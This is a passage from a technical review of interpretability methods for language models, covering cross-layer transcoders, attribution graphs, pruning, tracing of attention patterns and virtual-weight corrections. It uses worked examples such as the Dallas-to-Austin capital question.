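Features also influence features at other token positions, through attention heads. A head copies information from one position to another in proportion to its attention to the source position, so the edge is also multiplied by that attention. If A has an activation of 2 on an earlier token, a head gives that token half of its attention, and A's direction has a weight of 1.2 on T after passing through the head's matrices, the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2. Attention varies from prompt to prompt, so only edges within one token position have a completely fixed weight.

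Dunefsky and colleagues trace a circuit by starting from one feature, computing how much each earlier feature contributes to it, keeping the largest contributors, and repeating the process for each of them. Cunningham and colleagues built their parenthesis tree the same way, but had to ablate each candidate feature separately.

These simpler edges would be of little use if transcoder features were harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The difference is too small to favour either kind, but it suggests that transcoder features are no harder to interpret. Of the interpretable features, 16 of the 38 from the SAE and 6 of the 41 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single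 token regardless of context.

### Features that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer, but models often write the same information to the residual stream at several layers. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, so anything written early becomes a smaller part of the total unless later layers write it again. Each layer's transcoder then needs its own feature for the repeated information, and the graph contains long chains of features that all mean the same thing.

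Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate output direction for the MLP at that layer and for every MLP after it. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones:

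$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \sum_i f_i^{\ell'}\, \mathbf{d}_i^{\,\ell' \to \ell}$$

All the features, in all layers, train together on one objective:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}\|\, f_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over layers. In the second, $\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}\|$ is the combined length of all the feature's output directions. Tanh rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately strong one. The penalty is therefore roughly a count of active features, whereas the SAE penalty also weakens the features that remain active.

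Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, with about 88 active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The 30-million-feature CLT for Haiku has about 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

### A copy of the model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's MLPs with the CLT and call the result a replacement model. The replacement for the research model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, but a replacement whose top prediction differs about half the time is still a poor guide to the original. Small errors in early layers also feed into later layers and grow.

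They therefore build a second version for each prompt they study, the local replacement model. It uses the CLT in place of the MLPs, with two additions that come from running the original model on the same prompt:

- At every layer and token position, it adds the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction.
- It keeps the attention patterns from the original run, and also the normalisation denominators. (A transformer rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP part reads it, and the denominator is the number it divides by.)

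The second addition makes the edges simple. The attention patterns and the denominators both depend on the whole vector, so if they could vary, every feature would slightly alter the influence of every other. Freezing both makes each direct path from one feature to another linear, but it also means that the graph does not explain the attention patterns.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly because it is built to, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. A more informative test is to change a feature and see how closely the two models still agree.

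### From edges to a readable graph

The attribution graph represents this local replacement model. It has a node for each active feature at each token position, each token of the prompt, and each likely next token. The likely next tokens are chosen in order of probability until they cover 95% of the total or there are ten of them. Error nodes represent what the CLT failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

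The weight of an edge is again the source's strength times a virtual weight, which now has to cover several output directions and the paths through attention:

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\;\mathbf{e}_t$$

The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps the target's reading direction back to the source's position and layer, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Only $J_\ell$ and the source's strength depend on the prompt.

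Unlike the edge scores of Marks and colleagues, these weights do not include the gradient of an output metric, so an edge keeps its full weight even if it doesn't affect the answer. The researcher takes the answer into account only afterwards, when deciding which parts of the graph to keep.

In one example, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". One of the features active at the end of the prompt promotes "DA". Its largest input, with a weight of 0.098, comes from a feature for the word "digital", and the next, at 0.083, from a feature for "analytics" and related words. The third, at 0.071, comes from an error node. The graph therefore shows which words "DA" came from, but nobody can label one of the main influences, even in this showcase example.

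The full graph can have millions of edges for a short prompt, and pruning reduces it to the parts that matter most for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that each becomes a share. A node's influence on the answer is the sum over all paths between them, where each path counts as the product of its shares. In matrix form, if *A* holds the shares, the influences are

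$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose an answer receives +3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y, and X receives 3 from Z and 1 from W. X has an influence of 0.75 and Y has 0.25. Z has 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, and W has 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. The influences total 1.75, and X and Z make up 75% of that. Adding Y would bring the share to 89%. The default rule keeps the most influential nodes up to 80% of the total, so it keeps X and Z and drops W and Y, even though Y was the only feature with a negative effect on the answer.

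A second pass prunes the edges, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. Together the two passes typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236. The pruned graph contains only what helps to explain a particular answer, so finding everything a feature does on a prompt requires the unpruned graph.

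The last step is to group features. The acronym prompt activates three features for "digital", which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them into one "supernode" because only the initial "D" matters for this prompt and all three feed the same later features. Grouping by hand takes a researcher one to two hours per graph and is somewhat subjective.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature from sample texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a large one. In one test, another model had to identify which of ten descriptions belonged to a given group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of the 50 most influential features and 67% for groups made by people. The comparison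 probably favours the automatic method, because both the method and the test rely on descriptions. The method also uses the prompt and the traced model's most likely answers, but it ignores a feature's place in the graph, which people take into account. On arithmetic prompts, the automatic groups were too coarse to show the known structure.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change some features in the original model and check whether other features and the answer respond as the graph predicts.

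Changing the strength of a cross-layer feature is harder because it writes to many layers. If a researcher added its output direction at layers 2 and 3, the model's own layer 3 might already respond to the change at layer 2, which would double-count the effect. Constrained patching avoids this by computing in advance what the MLP outputs in a range of layers would be with the feature at its new strength. It holds the outputs at those values and lets the model run freely only after that range. Attention patterns also stay frozen.

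Such a test is informative mainly about a changed feature's indirect effects. Within the range, the feature affects the features it feeds directly almost by definition, because the calculation uses the same fixed weights as the graph. If, according to the graph, A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A will automatically weaken B, so the test is whether C and the word also decline.

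Setting features to zero often changes the answer too little, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. They suspect they have to overcompensate because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also try several layer ranges and choose the one with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a link exists, but the results do not measure the effect of simply removing the feature.

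### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the whole procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could have reached this answer by identifying the state and then its capital, or by using a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Several features in the graph respond to contexts about Texas but not to Dallas or Austin in particular, and Lindsey and colleagues put these in a "Texas" group. Most of the group's input comes from features for "Dallas", and a little comes from features for the word "state". The "Texas" features raise the probability of "Austin" both directly and by activating a group labelled "say Austin". One feature in the "say Austin" group is most active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but it belongs there because the token it promotes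 most is "Austin".

A parallel branch starts from the word "capital". Some of its features respond to words for "capital" in several languages. The branch activates a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the direct association.

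Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before running any interventions. They then suppressed one group at a time by setting it to −2 times its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model answered with other capitals, Albany and Sacramento at about a third each. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" stopped the model from naming a capital. In each case the graph correctly predicted what would change and what would not, though only on this one prompt.

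One test replaces the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar prompt about the state containing Oakland and found a group of "California" features in the position that "Texas" had occupied. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts, each time setting "Texas" to −2.

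| Features swapped in | City in the prompt they came from | Multiplier | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | +2 | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | +2 | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | +8 | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | +8 | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | +8 | Constantinople, 93% |

This is strong evidence that Haiku represents the place in a separate step, then uses that representation to look up the capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Constantinople". The features for the three places that are not US states needed a much larger multiplier, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit that normally works with states.

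The swap doesn't measure how much the two-step route normally contributes compared with the shortcut. At −2, the "Texas" features push against "Austin" instead of just being absent, so they may cancel the shortcut as well. The graph also doesn't show what else the "Texas" features do. Each one stands for something more specific than Texas, and they are grouped only because they play the same role on this prompt. Removing them would probably affect the model's predictions on many other texts about Texas, but other prompts would be needed to find out how.

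The result also appears in other models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, found a "Texas" step and shortcuts past it in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Patel and colleagues tested 100 questions of this kind on the same model, half about US states and half about countries. Their automatic method found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Setting that group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely. This is better evidence about removal than the Haiku experiments because it covers many prompts and needs no negative multiples. *ADAG* (2026), which groups MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, includes the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin"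 as the most likely answer, at 53%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22%.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Sometimes error nodes hide the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

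Inactive features are also missing from the graph, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, the graph omits the "can't answer" features because they are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing such prompts with ones about an invented name, Michael Batkin. Removing the features for a known person could therefore cause a refusal that someone could not predict from the original graph.

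### Per-layer or cross-layer transcoders

All the steps above also work with a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a CLT, but the choice affects both the graph and the compute required. On one analogy prompt, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The CLT graph has first-layer features in place of that path.

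Shorter paths also lose less influence to error nodes. On another prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt's tokens with the CLT, and the rest came from error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% came from tokens. The share of direct inputs to important nodes that came from features or tokens was almost the same, at 80% with the CLT and 78% with per-layer transcoders, so the gap probably arises because losses build up along a path. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, a path of two steps keeps 64% of the influence and a path of four steps keeps only 41%.

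A CLT can hide steps that the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce one another from layer to layer. If the model works this way too, the simpler CLT graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer. This matters for interventions because a researcher who wants to intervene on layer 10 needs to know what that layer does.

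A CLT also has many more parameters, since each feature needs an output direction for every later layer. In a model with *n* layers, a CLT has about *n*/2 times as many output weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs at least as good for a given amount of training compute, because they need fewer features. *The Circuits Research Landscape* compared several designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs generally performed better even at roughly equal parameter counts, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

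### What it takes to trace a circuit in an open model

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs. The library, *circuit-tracer*, is the work of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). It computes the graph for a prompt, prunes it with the default thresholds described above, displays it in a browser, and lets the user set features to new values to test it. It needs a model with open weights and transcoders that someone has already trained. A version from 2026 supports these:

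| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | per-layer and CLT |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | per-layer and CLT |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | CLT |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | per-layer |

The free GPUs in Google Colab, which have 15 GB of memory, are enough to compute graphs for Gemma-2-2B. The website Neuronpedia lets users make graphs without programming, and they had made more than 7,000 by August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrated the Dallas experiment there. Suppressing the "Texas" step changed the answer to "Albany", suppressing the "capital" step changed it to "Texas", and adding a California feature changed it to "Sacramento". Anyone can repeat these main steps of the case in a browser, on an open model. However, prompts have to be short. Graphs for the 4-billion-parameter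 version of Qwen-3 were limited to 64 tokens at the time, and *The Circuits Research Landscape* lists scaling to thousands of tokens as an open problem.

Training new transcoders is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. A CLT with 5 million features for Gemma-2-9B would take about 3,844 hours, roughly 18 times as long for a model between four and five times the size.

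In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library that makes this more practical for academic groups. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computing time, because training reads the activations of every layer over hundreds of millions of tokens. The activations for this run would have filled about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced that to 4 terabytes, but storing the numbers less precisely introduced an error of 12.5%.

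So far, these tools have mostly produced graphs with frozen attention, in which a feature can influence the information an attention head moves but not which tokens the head attends to. Neuronpedia can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own interpretable nodes, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Neuronpedia's example is again the question about Dallas.

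## How do features influence where attention looks?

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally", so some attention heads must have carried the name forward. But the graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why those heads attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad". The Anthropic paper *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces the attention patterns back to features.

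### Queries, keys and the attention score

At every token position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score from position *q* to position *k* is the dot product of the query at *q* and the key at *k*, divided by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function then turns the scores for all positions up to *q* into shares that add up to 1:

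$$\alpha_{qk} = \frac{\exp(s_{qk})}{\sum_{j \le q} \exp(s_{qj})}$$

The head averages the values, weighted by these shares, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at *q*. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions information comes from, while values determine what information is moved. A graph with frozen attention traces influence only through the values.

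The query depends linearly on the residual stream at *q*, and the key on the residual stream at *k*. If an SAE splits both activations into features, bias and error, the score splits as well. Let *M* be the product of the query and key matrices, $W_Q^\top W_K / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and let **r** be the bias plus the error at a position. Then

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\, f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\; \mathbf{d}_i^\top M \mathbf{d}_j \;+\; \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\, \mathbf{d}_i^\top M \mathbf{r}_k \;+\; \sum_j f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\, \mathbf{r}_q^\top M \mathbf{d}_j \;+\; \mathbf{r}_q^\top M \mathbf{r}_k$$

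The double sum has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. Each term is the product of the two strengths and a fixed weight, which can be negative. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so in those models a pair's weight also depends on the distance between the tokens. The other terms involve the bias or the error on at least one side. All the terms together add up to exactly the score if the normalisation before the attention layer is treated as linear. Liu and Deng derive the same expansion without the error terms, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used SAE features to explain attention within a circuit.

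As an example with invented numbers, suppose a prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and ends with "Answer: (". Two features are active on the last token and two on "1945". The pair weights are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3.

| Query side (last token) | "correct answer", strength 3 | "year", strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "multiple-choice answer comes next", strength 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
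| "opening bracket", strength 1 | 1 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 × 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 |

The four terms add up to 3.5. If the bias and error terms come to 0.5, the score for "1945" is 4.0. On the two wrong options, the "year" feature is equally strong but the "correct answer" feature is inactive, so each scores 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4. If the head attends only to these three positions, softmax gives "1945" about 95% of the attention. This share depends only on the two "correct answer" terms, which raise the score for "1945" above the others, because the remaining terms are the same at all three positions.

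### Which head carries which edge

Explaining one head's attention scores is useful only if that head carried something relevant. This is hard to establish in a transcoder graph, because chains of heads can connect two features several layers apart. With 16 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one head or skip the layer, so there are 17 options per layer and about 1.4 million paths through five layers, not counting detours through other tokens.

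Kamath and colleagues avoid these chains by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer, and the contribution of head *h* to it, which they call its head loading, is

$$f_s\, f_t \,\big(\mathbf{d}_t^\top O_h V_h\, \mathbf{d}_s\big)\, \alpha_h$$

where *s* is the source feature, *t* is the target feature, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention from the target's position to the source's. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 1.5, and two heads both have a weight of 0.4 in the bracket. If one gives the source 90% of its attention and the other 10%, their loadings are 1.08 and 0.12.

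This choice puts the MLPs back between the features, so the edges through them are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Transcoders had solved this problem. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors then built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

### What the worked cases found

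In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the copying takes two steps. First, heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, mainly because "first name" features on the query side interact with "title preceding name" features on the key side. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", another small set of heads attends to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

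To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where certain heads computed their keys. Steering the features negatively made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". The values were unchanged, so the heads could still have copied the name. This is good evidence that the features affect the prediction through attention. The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

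Given a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (large). The earlier graph for this prompt had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not show why the meaning flipped. A limited group of attention heads carries these edges, and their attention depends on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Inhibiting the "opposite" features led the model to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

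The clearest case for tracing attention is a yes-or-no question about a banana's colour. Haiku answers yes when asked whether the banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer receive input from much the same features on "banana", so the inputs don't explain why the answers differ. The graphs differ in which attention heads carry this input. "Concordance heads" carry it when the colour fits, and "discordance heads" carry it when the colour doesn't. Together, the "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse.

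In the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, but only in the queries of these heads. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer flipped to "No". The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given.

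### Does the multiple-choice explanation hold more widely?

For the question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues found roughly the same mechanism as in the invented example. Attention heads attend to the option on which a "correct answer" feature is active and copy its letter. They attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the feature on option B and adding it to A or C supported this account. The researchers could not trace how the model identifies the correct option, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

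The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a feature marking the correct option cannot work when the question comes after the options, because a language model reads from left to right and has no access to the question while it processes them. The post compared both orders in three Llama 3 models, testing each on a type of question that the model answered with at least 90% accuracy in either order. Nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the answer in both orders, which suggests a shared mechanism that does not need the feature.

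This weakens the case for a general "correct answer" mechanism but does not refute the result for Haiku. Different features can determine where the same head attends in different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found such a head in GPT-2 small. It moves the right name to the end of sentences like "John gave the bottle to", but its input signals depend on the order in which the two names appeared.

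Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, then examined Haiku's answer-selection head on ordinary text. None of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head also helps the model repeat a speaker's name in a dialogue or choose a label for a text's sentiment, with different features active each time. A label based only on the original prompt would therefore miss most of what the head does. The researchers' best guess is that it has one general function, matching what the model is about to produce with content marked as relevant. But they had looked at only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test.

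### Too many pairs, and too many heads

If 100 features are active at each of two positions, the attention score between them is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs in every head. Kamath and colleagues list the largest terms, which works when a few dominate, but a list for one prompt doesn't give a rule for other prompts. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second part of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776. Judging by the top feature pairs, the head seemed to do this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

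Some of the attention score may also lie outside the known features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) finds the relevant directions without an SAE by comparing keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't. In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. Swapping the five category directions between two items moved much of the attention from one to the other, but not all of it. The method measures how much of each score remains unexplained, but researchers must know beforehand which property to look for.

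A list of the feature pairs that contribute to one position's attention score is not enough to explain how much attention that position gets, because softmax makes its share depend on the scores of other positions too. For example, a head can implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A the higher score. The contributions to B's score are the same whether or not A is present, but B gets a smaller share of attention when A is there. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions for every position, but they have to look for the important competing positions by hand.

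Franco and colleagues deal with this by measuring effects on the attention share itself. Their method, ACC++, splits what each earlier component writes into the separate directions that the head reads. It ranks these pieces by their effect on the share after softmax, then removes them, starting with the largest effect, until the share falls below a threshold. Its predecessor used a linear stand-in for attention and separated the pieces less finely. On the two-name sentences in Gemma-2-2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. But the pieces are not learned features, and only 31% of them in Gemma had a description that fitted their strongest examples reliably better than random examples.

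Influence also spreads over many attention heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" in GPT-2. More than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". They then trained the model further with a penalty on every connection between tokens, which left 0.22% of the connections active and raised its prediction loss only from 3.48 to 3.50. After this training, five heads accounted for 80% of the influence. In one of these heads, features related to "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, and features for bracketed tokens drove the queries, whereas in Haiku the "opposite" features acted on the query side. The extra training makes the graph far easier to read, but the graph describes the retrained model, and spreading the influence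 over so many heads may serve a purpose in the original.

The OpenMOSS graphs for Qwen3-1.7B replace the attention layers instead. They use the method from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which learns many small attention units. Each unit writes along one direction, and groups of units share query and key matrices. For each unit, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the single features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention. Each unit's queries and keys still have many dimensions, so they are no simpler than those of an ordinary head.

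### What a feature's list of effects leaves out

In the invented example, removing the "multiple-choice answer comes next" feature lowers the score advantage of "1945" from 3.6 to 0.6 and its share of attention from 95% to 48%. If full attention to an option raises its letter's logit by 4, the head's contribution to "B" falls from 3.8 to 1.9, while its contribution to each wrong letter rises from about 0.1 to 1.0. If attention is frozen, removing the feature changes none of these numbers. The feature carries no information about any letter, so the graph shows no effect through this head.

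The omission can be even broader on the key side. A feature that makes a token attract attention affects how much of the token's other information gets copied, including information unrelated to the feature. Ablating the feature and letting the whole model recompute captures this effect, as do the gradient-based node scores of Marks and colleagues, but neither method separates it from the feature's other effects.

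Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, reports that Haiku answered all of 129 two-option questions correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the correct option in 93% of cases, but the answer-selection heads no longer reliably attended to that option.

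The researchers traced this to one query-side feature, normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. It interacts negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side, which lowers the attention scores of tokens where those features are active. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature is negligible. Steering the feature negatively raised accuracy to 93%, as did steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. A list of what this feature writes to later layers would therefore not show how it changes the answer.

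The explanation is incomplete. Suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that several harm-related features contribute. Error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways they have not worked out.

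## What does one feature read from and write to across all inputs?

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but anyone who removes a feature from a model removes it for every prompt. To know what the removal might affect, they need the feature's connections across all inputs. They could average thousands of graphs, but it takes less computation to start with the feature's two fixed vectors, one that it reads along and one that it writes along, whatever the text. Researchers compare these vectors with those of other features, with the model's weight matrices, or with similar features in neighbouring layers. Each comparison produces a list of connections, and the lists for the same feature can be very different.

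### Virtual weights

A virtual weight is the part of a transcoder edge that doesn't depend on the prompt, so it describes how strongly two features could interact on any input. In a cross-layer transcoder, an upstream feature *s* may write to several layers before the downstream feature *t* reads, and the virtual weight adds up these contributions:

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell_s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$$

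Computing this for every other feature shows which upstream features could excite or inhibit a given feature, and which downstream features it could excite or inhibit. The calculation doesn't require running the model on any text, but it leaves out influence that passes through attention heads or through a third feature.

Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. A few of the connections made sense, such as those to another game-name feature and to a feature for ultimate frisbee. Many others had no clear relation to games, which the researchers attribute to interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight. If two features are never active on the same token, the weight between them has no effect on ordinary text, even if it is large.

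The pentagon from the first section shows where these weights come from. Suppose a network has to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover each one. Ideally, each feature would connect only to its own copy, with a weight of 1, and the other 20 weights would be zero. But the directions in a regular pentagon are 72 or 144 degrees apart, so ten of those weights are 0.31 and the other ten are −0.81. The task requires none of these 20 weights, which exist only because five features have to fit into two dimensions.

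In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two larger networks of this kind from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights that the task required were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the required and interference weights overlapped in size, so a simple cutoff could not separate them. These are preliminary results from artificial tasks, but they explain why sorting a list of weights by size may not help.

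The number of pairs adds to the problem. A dictionary of 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs, so some unrelated pairs will have large weights by chance. The same problem arises, with fewer pairs, in maps of attention heads and neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) screens 630 million possible connections in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B.

### Correcting for features that are never active together

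Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by measuring how often two features are active on the same token. They multiply each virtual weight by a factor computed from a large sample of text:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

TWERA stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution", and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all tokens in the sample. The fraction is the upstream feature's average strength, with more weight on tokens where the downstream feature is stronger. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero.

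Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "chess" feature has a strength of 2 on ten of 1,000 tokens and is inactive on the rest, and that four upstream features have virtual weights to it.

| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | Average strength where "chess" is active | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tax law" | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "checkers" | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "board game" | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
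| "the" | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

The "board game" feature has a strength of 3 on eight of the ten tokens, which gives the average of 2.4. The "tax law" feature has the largest raw weight, but it is never active on a token about chess, so the correction removes that weight. For the real game-name feature, the correction kept the two sensible connections mentioned above and removed many unrelated ones.

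The other two rows illustrate problems that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The "the" feature has almost no direct influence per unit of strength, yet it ranks second because it is so strong on these tokens. In practice, the correction gave high scores to many extremely small virtual weights, so it does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly. The "checkers" feature may keep "chess" inactive on many other tokens, but because the two are never active together, the correction treats "checkers" the same as "tax law". For the same reason, a corrected list could omit the features for well-known people that suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features.

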